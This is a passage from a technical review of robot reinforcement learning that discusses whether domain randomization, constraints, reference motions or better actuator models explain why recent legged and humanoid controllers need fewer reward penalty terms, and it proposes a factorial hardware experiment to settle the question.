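| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s | 1.66 m/s on average |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran faster but dragged a hip and three of its feet along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward used in this case already penalized abrupt commands, so smoothness alone was not enough. The safer reward also includes a term for holding the torso at the right height, which directly discourages dragging the hip.

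The experiment did not test randomization without the safety terms, so it does not show whether randomization can replace them. As with shuffling, randomized friction might have discouraged the dragging if most of the range lay above the simulator's default value. The experiment did show that the safety terms mattered when the physics was fixed, and that adding randomization to them further improved speed on the real robot.

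Wide ranges also led to over-exertion, which the speed figures don't show. On the real robot, policies trained on the full feasible ranges used more hip torque than policies trained with the same reward on the model's narrower ranges. That reward has no torque term. Ma and colleagues dealt with the over-exertion by narrowing the ranges, but a torque penalty might have allowed them to keep the wider ones.

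They also tried the method on a robot hand that rotates a cube. The human reward had six terms, including penalties on torque and on the work done by the motors. The model's reward had four terms and neither of these penalties, and training randomized more parameters than before. The best policy turned the cube by 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the human design. The average policy turned it by 4.7 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human design never dropped it. Because the penalties and the ranges changed together, the result does not show that the randomization made the two missing penalties unnecessary.

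### What a two-way search would need

DrEureka chooses the reward before it adds any randomization and doesn't change it afterward, even if the new ranges make a penalty redundant or make the robot push too hard. Ma and colleagues split the problem this way because searching over rewards and ranges at once would take a lot of computation.

Training accounts for most of that expense. Eurekaverse is a related system that generates training environments. A full run takes about 15 dollars of language-model use but about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots. DrEureka's 16 sets of ranges, with three random seeds each, require 48 training runs. Trying every set with 16 different rewards would require 768.

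An option that needs less compute is to choose the ranges first, then keep them fixed while halving one penalty at a time and retraining. With ten penalties and three seeds for each, this takes 30 runs. It would miss penalties that matter only in combination, but would find those that the randomization has clearly made redundant.

Any such search also has to test every candidate at the same level of randomization. Ma and colleagues could not pick the best of their 16 sets of ranges in simulation, because each policy had trained on a different set. Total reward can't serve as the score, because removing a penalty raises it even if the robot behaves as before.

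### Limits in place of weights

An engineer can avoid choosing some of the weights by setting limits instead. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with only three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth commands. Eleven constraints cover the rest, such as joint limits, unwanted contacts, foot slip and foot height. The training problem becomes

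maximize J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every constraint k

where J is the expected reward, Cₖ is the average of one measured quantity and dₖ is its limit. A foot-slip limit, for example, is 0.2 m/s for the four-legged robots. Some constraints limit a probability instead, such as the chance that a joint leaves its permitted range.

The algorithm adds a term to the reward for each constraint:

(1/t) log(dₖ − Cₖ)

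This term falls steeply as the robot approaches the limit. Its slope acts as a penalty weight of 1/(t(dₖ − Cₖ)), where t is a fixed setting, so training in effect sets the weight according to how close the robot is to the limit. If the limit is 0.2 m/s, the weight is five times as large for a robot that slips at 0.19 m/s as for one that slips at 0.15 m/s.

This should help when the randomization ranges change. In the one-step problem from the section on simulator exploits, a policy corrects an error with a motor whose strength varies by s, and both the variation and an effort penalty make the correction smaller. Suppose the engineer wants commands of at most 0.8 times the error. If the motor's strength doesn't vary, an effort weight of 0.25 makes the command exactly 0.8 times the error.

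| Variation in motor strength (s) | Command with a fixed weight of 0.25 | Command with a limit of 0.8 | Weight that the limit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0 |

With the fixed weight, the robot becomes more sluggish as the randomization range widens. With the limit, the penalty shrinks as randomization does more to keep commands small, and the command stays at 0.8 until randomization alone pushes it lower. The limit can't prevent that drop because it only sets a maximum.

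### How much retuning limits save

Kim and colleagues drew friction, delay, controller gains and several other quantities from fixed distributions, so they did not test limits under changing randomization ranges. Their evidence comes from switching robots, which also changes the physics, though in a different way.

They trained six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing between 11 and 135 kg, and changed only one of the three reward weights by hand. That weight, on torque, varied thirtyfold between robots even after an automatic correction for their mass. Some limits also changed, such as the humanoid's slip limit, which was 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 because of its box-shaped feet. But a limit on slip or foot height is easier to set than a weight because an engineer can measure the quantity directly.

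Kim and colleagues also tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms on one four-legged robot, Raibo, and used it unchanged on ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. The second robot followed commands poorly and held its legs in odd positions. The version with constraints kept its performance much better. They attribute the failure to the size of the reward terms, which differed considerably between the robots, so the old weights no longer balanced them. Wider randomization could upset the balance in a similar way.

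A small demonstration compares tuning with reward weights to tuning with constraints. The starting policy had too much body contact, too much foot slip and the wrong gait. Fixing all three took nine rounds with reward weights, which ranged from 1 to 10,000, and three rounds with constraints. Adding the last weight, for the gait, raised foot slip from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s, whereas slip stayed below its limit of 0.1 m/s when the gait constraint was added. The slip result is more informative than the number of rounds, which depends on how well the engineer guesses.

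In another test, the robot still met every limit when the torque weight and then the smoothness weight were doubled. Widening a randomization range changes the training problem more than this, because it can make a limit harder to meet. On very slippery floors, for example, some slip may be unavoidable at the commanded speed. The robot must then slow down to stay within the slip limit, or the engineer must loosen it.

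Limits also need to be introduced gradually. *CaT* (2024), which enforces constraints on legged robots by terminating episodes, reports that learning failed completely when the enforcement was too strict. An untrained robot breaks some constraint almost immediately and gets no chance to improve. Kim and colleagues avoid this by loosening each limit to just above the robot's current performance. If the limit is 0.2 m/s and an untrained robot slips at 1.1 m/s, the temporary limit is 1.104 m/s. It tightens as the robot improves, so no separate penalty schedule is needed.

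### A limit that holds only on average

Randomization creates another difficulty for limits, because a robot can meet a limit on average and still exceed it in some conditions. Suppose its feet slip at 0.05 m/s on 80 percent of the simulated floors and at 0.6 m/s on the rest. The average is 0.16 m/s, within a limit of 0.2 m/s. If the real floor resembles the slippery ones, the robot slips at three times the limit.

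*SPiDR* reports similar failures on hardware. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization satisfied their safety constraints in simulation but clearly violated them on a real Go1 and a remote-controlled race car. Possible causes include averaging over the simulators and errors that all the simulators share.

The remedy in *SPiDR* is to raise the safety cost wherever the randomized simulators' results diverge. At each training step, the method applies the same command in several simulators with different physical parameters, measures how far the resulting states spread, and adds this spread, multiplied by a number λ, to the safety cost. With this change, the policies met their constraints on both machines. They earned about as much reward as before on the Go1, and more on the car, because slower driving stopped the car from overshooting its target.

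Wider ranges usually make the simulators' results differ more, so the added penalty should grow with the randomization even if λ stays the same. The engineer still has to choose λ, which controls how cautious the robot is. If λ is too large, the robot avoids situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

Kim and colleagues' limits on joint position, speed and torque held on a real robot, Raibo. Over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, its joints left their permitted ranges 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the time, respectively, against a limit of 2.5 percent for each. The policy had stayed well inside these limits in simulation, which left a margin for differences between the simulator and the robot. An engineer who widens the randomization ranges should therefore check how much of that margin remains in the worst simulated conditions, as well as on average.

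## Are short reward lists due to randomization or to something else?

Several recent humanoid projects train with far fewer reward terms than SOLO's 21, and they also randomize the physics. Randomization probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because similar short reward lists have worked with quite different amounts of randomization.

### A short reward for walking

The best-known pairing of a short reward with heavy randomization comes from Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They used FastSAC, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience instead of discarding it after each update. On a single consumer graphics card, it trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes, and the team then ran them on the real robots. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms. This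 one has fewer than ten:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Follow the commanded walking speed |
| Turn tracking | Follow the commanded turning rate |
| Foot height | Guide the swinging foot |
| Default pose | Avoid extreme joint positions |
| Foot orientation and crossing | Keep the feet parallel and apart |
| Alive reward | Stay upright, paid at every step |
| Torso orientation | Keep the torso near vertical |
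| Action rate | Smooth the commands |

Training varied friction, mass, joint-controller gains, command delay and, on the G1, the centre of mass. It also included rough terrain and pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The penalties started small and grew as episodes got longer, so they reached full weight only once the robot had learned not to fall.

Seo and colleagues keep both an action-rate penalty and a reward for lifting the feet, although random delay can partly replace the first and rough ground the second. They say that they add a term only if it is necessary, so keeping these two is stronger evidence that the terms are needed than it would be if the reward were inherited from older code. Randomization is more likely to have replaced the foot-slip penalty, which their reward lacks. But they did not train the short list with fixed physics, or a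 long list with randomized physics, so the paper can't show whether randomization is why the list is short.

### One reward with three levels of randomization

Policies that imitate recorded human motion offer a better comparison, because several teams have used almost the same reward. It comes from Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, whose G1 performed cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps. The policy earns four scores for matching the position, orientation, speed and rotation rate of selected body parts, and pays three penalties:

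r = Σ exp(−eₖ/σₖ²) − λ₁(joint limits) − λ₂(action rate) − λ₃(self-collision)

Here eₖ is the squared tracking error averaged over the body parts, and σₖ sets how much error the score tolerates. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, reused these terms and weights without tuning and added a score for moving objects correctly. Seo and colleagues also followed this reward in their motion-tracking experiments. The three teams randomized different things:

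| Team | What varied on the robot |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Torso centre of mass, joint offsets, pushes, sensor noise |
| Liao and colleagues | Torso centre of mass, joint offsets, friction, random disturbances |
| Seo and colleagues | Centre of mass, joint offsets, friction, body mass, joint-controller gains, pushes |

All three got policies to work on the real G1. Seo and colleagues found that the extra randomization made the robot steadier, though they give no figures and had also changed the learning algorithm. The extra randomization seems to have improved robustness, but the short reward list had already worked without it.

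Every team in the table still used disturbances and a shifting centre of mass, so none of them shows what happens with completely fixed physics. Laikago comes closer to that case because it transferred without randomization or penalties, but it too followed a reference gait.

### Reference motions that carry the style

A recorded motion already specifies how high to lift a foot, when to put it down and how to hold the arms, so it can replace rewards for foot clearance and air time and most posture penalties. It can also partly replace a foot-slip penalty, because sliding a foot that is still in the recording lowers the score for matching speed, although averaging over body parts weakens this effect.

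This only works if the recorded foot really does stand still. Humans and robots have different proportions, and converting a motion from one to the other often leaves feet that slide or sink into the floor. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier projects needed extra terms for contact, slip and air time to compensate for such flaws. Their own conversion method fixes each standing foot in place and enforces joint limits while it adapts the motion. To test the value of cleaner references, they trained policies on motions from four conversion methods with the same reward settings:

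| Conversion method | Success when handling objects | Success on raised terrain |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

These results come from simulation, where a policy succeeds if it stays close enough to the reference. Better references clearly helped, but sliding feet may not have been the main problem. In GMR's references for the object tasks, the feet slid only 2 percent of the time, but the hands often sank into the objects. On flat ground, policies trained on an existing dataset with some foot sliding succeeded every time, as did those trained on the cleaner motions. Showing that clean references replace a slip penalty would require adding the penalty back for the flawed references and checking whether the gap closes.

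They also found that when they varied an object's shape and position during training but kept a single reference motion, the policies did poorly because they could not explore far from that reference. Generating a new reference for each variation gave 79 percent success overall. They concede that more reward terms might also have helped. In this case, randomizing the task created a need for more reference motions or perhaps a longer reward.

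Reference motions don't guarantee a short reward list, either. *Before the Body Moves* (2026) combines recorded motions with wide randomization, including leg-motor stiffness from half to twice the default. Its reward still has eight terms besides tracking, two of which concern how long the feet stay in the air. *VICAR* (2026), which trains the G1 on motions taken from video, keeps the same three penalties as Liao and colleagues.

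### Better actuator models

If the simulated motors behave like the real ones, a policy has fewer simulation errors to exploit, so the designer has fewer exploits to penalize. Ha and colleagues trace accurate motor models to a four-legged robot in 2018 and to Hwangbo and colleagues' 2019 controller, which used a neural network trained to imitate the motors. That controller still had a foot-clearance reward, which makes sense because a motor model doesn't represent uneven ground.

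The strongest case for modelling is *Towards bridging the gap*, from ETH Zurich. The team hangs a robot in the air, moves its legs for about 20 seconds and records the joint positions. It then searches for simulator settings that reproduce the recording. Each joint has four settings (inertia, damping, friction and position offset), and one delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 settings. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

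The team credits the fitted simulator for its four-term reward. These are the weights for Tytan, a 52 kg four-legged robot:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tracking of commanded speed and turning | +0.2 |
| Energy use, in watts | −0.00016 |
| Collisions with joint limits or between thighs and surroundings | −1.0 |
| Foot speed at touchdown | −0.1 |

The reward has no action-rate penalty, but its energy term discourages some of the same rapid changes in commands. If the targets for Tytan's eight hip joints flipped between half a radian above and half a radian below their actual positions, too fast for the legs to follow, the motors would produce about 690 watts of heat, based on the published motor constants. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the energy penalty would be about 0.055 per step, compared with a maximum tracking reward of 0.4. Rapid changes that need little torque would still incur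 almost no penalty.

The team also trained three policies for the four-legged ANYmal with the same rewards and without randomizing the robot's dynamics. The policy trained without a motor model lost control of the real robot within about three seconds of walking forward. With either the fitted model or a neural-network motor model, the robot walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. This short reward therefore needed an adequate motor model to work without dynamics randomization. Nobody tested wide randomization or extra penalties on the failed policy, so either might have worked too.

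This approach still randomized ground friction, pushes, terrain and sensor noise during training. The random friction, which has little to do with the motor model, may partly explain why the reward has no slip penalty.

Policies can still exploit some flaws in a well-modelled simulator. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) uses both fitted motor models and randomization, but still penalizes braking power above 150 watts in the knees. Without this penalty, a policy can exploit the way the simulator cuts off excessive torque, which on the real robot triggers overcurrent protection and shuts the robot down. The project also penalizes foot slip, abrupt commands and joint-limit violations.

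### Termination, symmetry, bounded actions and optimizers

Some penalties have disappeared from the reward because another part of training now discourages the same behavior. The most important example is ending an episode when the robot makes a mistake. Seo and colleagues end it when any part of the robot except the feet touches the ground, which can replace a penalty on unwanted contact. They discount future reward by 3 percent per step when training their walking policies, so a robot that ends a long episode early loses about 32 steps' worth of reward. This loss is a heavy penalty with no weight to tune, provided the robot earns a positive reward on average. The alive reward helps keep that average positive, which is one reason to keep it.

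In motion tracking, episodes end when the body strays too far from the recording. This rule can replace penalties on falling and extreme tilt, but it doesn't discourage smaller errors. The limits also shape the motion, much as a reward would. To teach the G1 a backflip off a wall, Yang and colleagues had to double the permitted position error for the hands and feet to half a metre and stop rewarding the robot for matching the recorded foot angle. The real robot then completed all five attempts.

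Training for symmetry could replace reward terms that discourage limping or uneven use of the legs. Seo and colleagues train on mirrored copies of the robot's experience, so what it learns about its left leg also applies to its right. They report more symmetric walking and faster learning. A symmetric gait can still slip or shake, so this method can't replace penalties on those faults.

Bounded actions could replace part of a joint-limit penalty. In FastSAC, the policy can't command a joint to a position beyond its physical limit, and the walking reward has no separate joint-limit term. Liao and colleagues allow targets beyond the limits because their soft joint controllers use the target mainly to set a torque. Their reward does penalize joints that get too close to their limits. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. FastSAC's bounds were meant to stabilize training,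 and the team later found that training was stable without them.

Soft joint controllers can also partly replace an action-rate penalty. Liao and colleagues choose the stiffness and damping so that each joint responds like a heavily damped spring with a natural frequency of 10 Hz. In that idealized model, a joint reproduces 94 percent of the amplitude of a 1 Hz movement but only 9 percent of that of a 25 Hz vibration, the fastest a 50 Hz policy can command. But the motor still has to produce the alternating torque, so the penalty remains useful for protecting it.

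A better optimizer mainly replaces reward terms that help a robot discover good behaviour. It doesn't explain FastSAC's short list, because the same reward also works with PPO, the standard algorithm for robot training, although PPO takes longer and struggles when pushes are frequent. Faster training may have helped indirectly by letting the team test many settings. What the robot practises also matters. Liao and colleagues restart training more often from the parts of a motion where the robot fails. Without this, one dance policy still failed at a cartwheel after 30,000 training iterations, which an engineer might have tried to fix by adding a reward for cartwheels. With it, the policy completed the whole dance after 8,000 iterations.

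Reward lists may also be short because some of the old terms were never needed, as Siekmann and colleagues found with Cassie on stairs. Engineers often start from an existing reward, add terms after each failure, and have little reason to remove any, so a list may be shorter simply because someone tried removing terms.

### Randomized robots that still need penalties

*Loco-Loco-RL* (Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz, 2026) combines heavy randomization with a long reward list, which is evidence against randomization being the main reason for short lists. The project varied joint friction, rotor inertia, maximum torque and maximum speed by 50 percent either way to avoid modeling the motors of a small humanoid. Its reward still has 13 penalties, including ones for foot slip and abrupt commands. The real robot moved cautiously on rough ground and sometimes did not follow its speed command in order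 to avoid a ledge. The paper did not test whether the robot needed all 13 penalties, so some may have been included out of habit.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Its G1 policy learned from recorded motions under randomized physics and can follow a motion, reach a pose or maximize a new reward on request. Training without the penalties barely changed the policy's simulated scores and sometimes improved them. On the real robot, however, the policy trained without penalties was highly unstable. It used large commands that the simulator did not model well, and it placed its feet less precisely.

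So motion data and randomization together were not enough to replace the penalties on this robot. The paper reports no fall counts, and it removed the penalties as a group, so one or two of them may account for most of the difference. It also did not test on the real robot a version trained with penalties but fixed physics, which would show whether randomization had at least made the penalties less important.

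### The experiment that would settle it

Studies usually test rewards and randomization separately. *CycleRL* (2026), a study of a self-balancing bicycle, removes reward terms in one set of simulated tests and types of randomization in another. It finds that removing the action penalty slightly improves balance, but it tests this only with full randomization, so it can't show whether the penalty would matter more with fixed physics.

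A better experiment would extend the four-policy latency test proposed earlier to three penalties (action rate, foot slip and torso tilt) and three kinds of randomization (delay, friction and centre of mass). Switching each of the six on or off gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A sensible starting point is the G1 walking over rough ground with the FastSAC reward plus a foot-slip penalty. Termination rules, symmetry, action bounds, joint controllers and the learning algorithm would stay the same.

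For each pair of penalty and randomization, the fall rates on the real robot would distinguish between the explanations. These figures are invented to show the patterns:

| Explanation | Fixed physics, no penalty | Fixed physics, penalty | Randomized, no penalty | Randomized, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization replaces the penalty | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The robot needs both | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
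| The penalty was never necessary | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Randomization makes the penalty necessary | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The remaining weights need retuning in every combination. Otherwise, a policy might fail only because its weights were tuned for different physics or penalties. Each combination should get the same tuning effort, for example five sets of weights with three random seeds each. That makes 960 training runs, which would take ten days on one graphics card at FastSAC's 15 minutes per run.

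*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) offers a good model for the controls. They changed one design choice at a time on the G1, kept the reward fixed, tested every version on the same 1,024 motions and repeated the study with a second seed. Each run took about 25 hours, so 960 runs would occupy one GPU for nearly three years. All their policies completed every simulated test without falling, so simulated falls could not have been used to rank them.

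The final choice of weights should therefore depend on hardware trials, as the results of *BFM-Zero* also suggest. One short trial of each of the 960 policies could identify the best weights for each combination. Ten new trials of each of the 192 selected policies would then measure their performance. At a minute per trial, this comes to 48 hours of robot time, not counting repairs.

The full design needs 480 trials in each of its four conditions because it measures a difference between differences: how much a penalty helps with fixed physics, minus how much it helps with randomized physics. With fall rates near 50 percent, ten trials per condition would give a standard error of about 32 percentage points. With 480, the error falls to about 5 points if the trials are independent. Trials with the same policy are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

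In *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021), switching off randomization made a real two-legged robot fail more often. The effect was smaller for walking than for balancing, and smaller on hard floors than on carpet. Testing only on a hard laboratory floor could therefore make randomization look less useful than it is.

Repeating the experiment with and without a fitted motor model would double the work, but it would test the main rival explanation. If the penalties become unnecessary whenever the motor model is accurate, whether or not the physics varies, then short reward lists are due to the motor model rather than randomization. The trials should also record motor temperature, current and foot slip, since fall rates don't measure wear.
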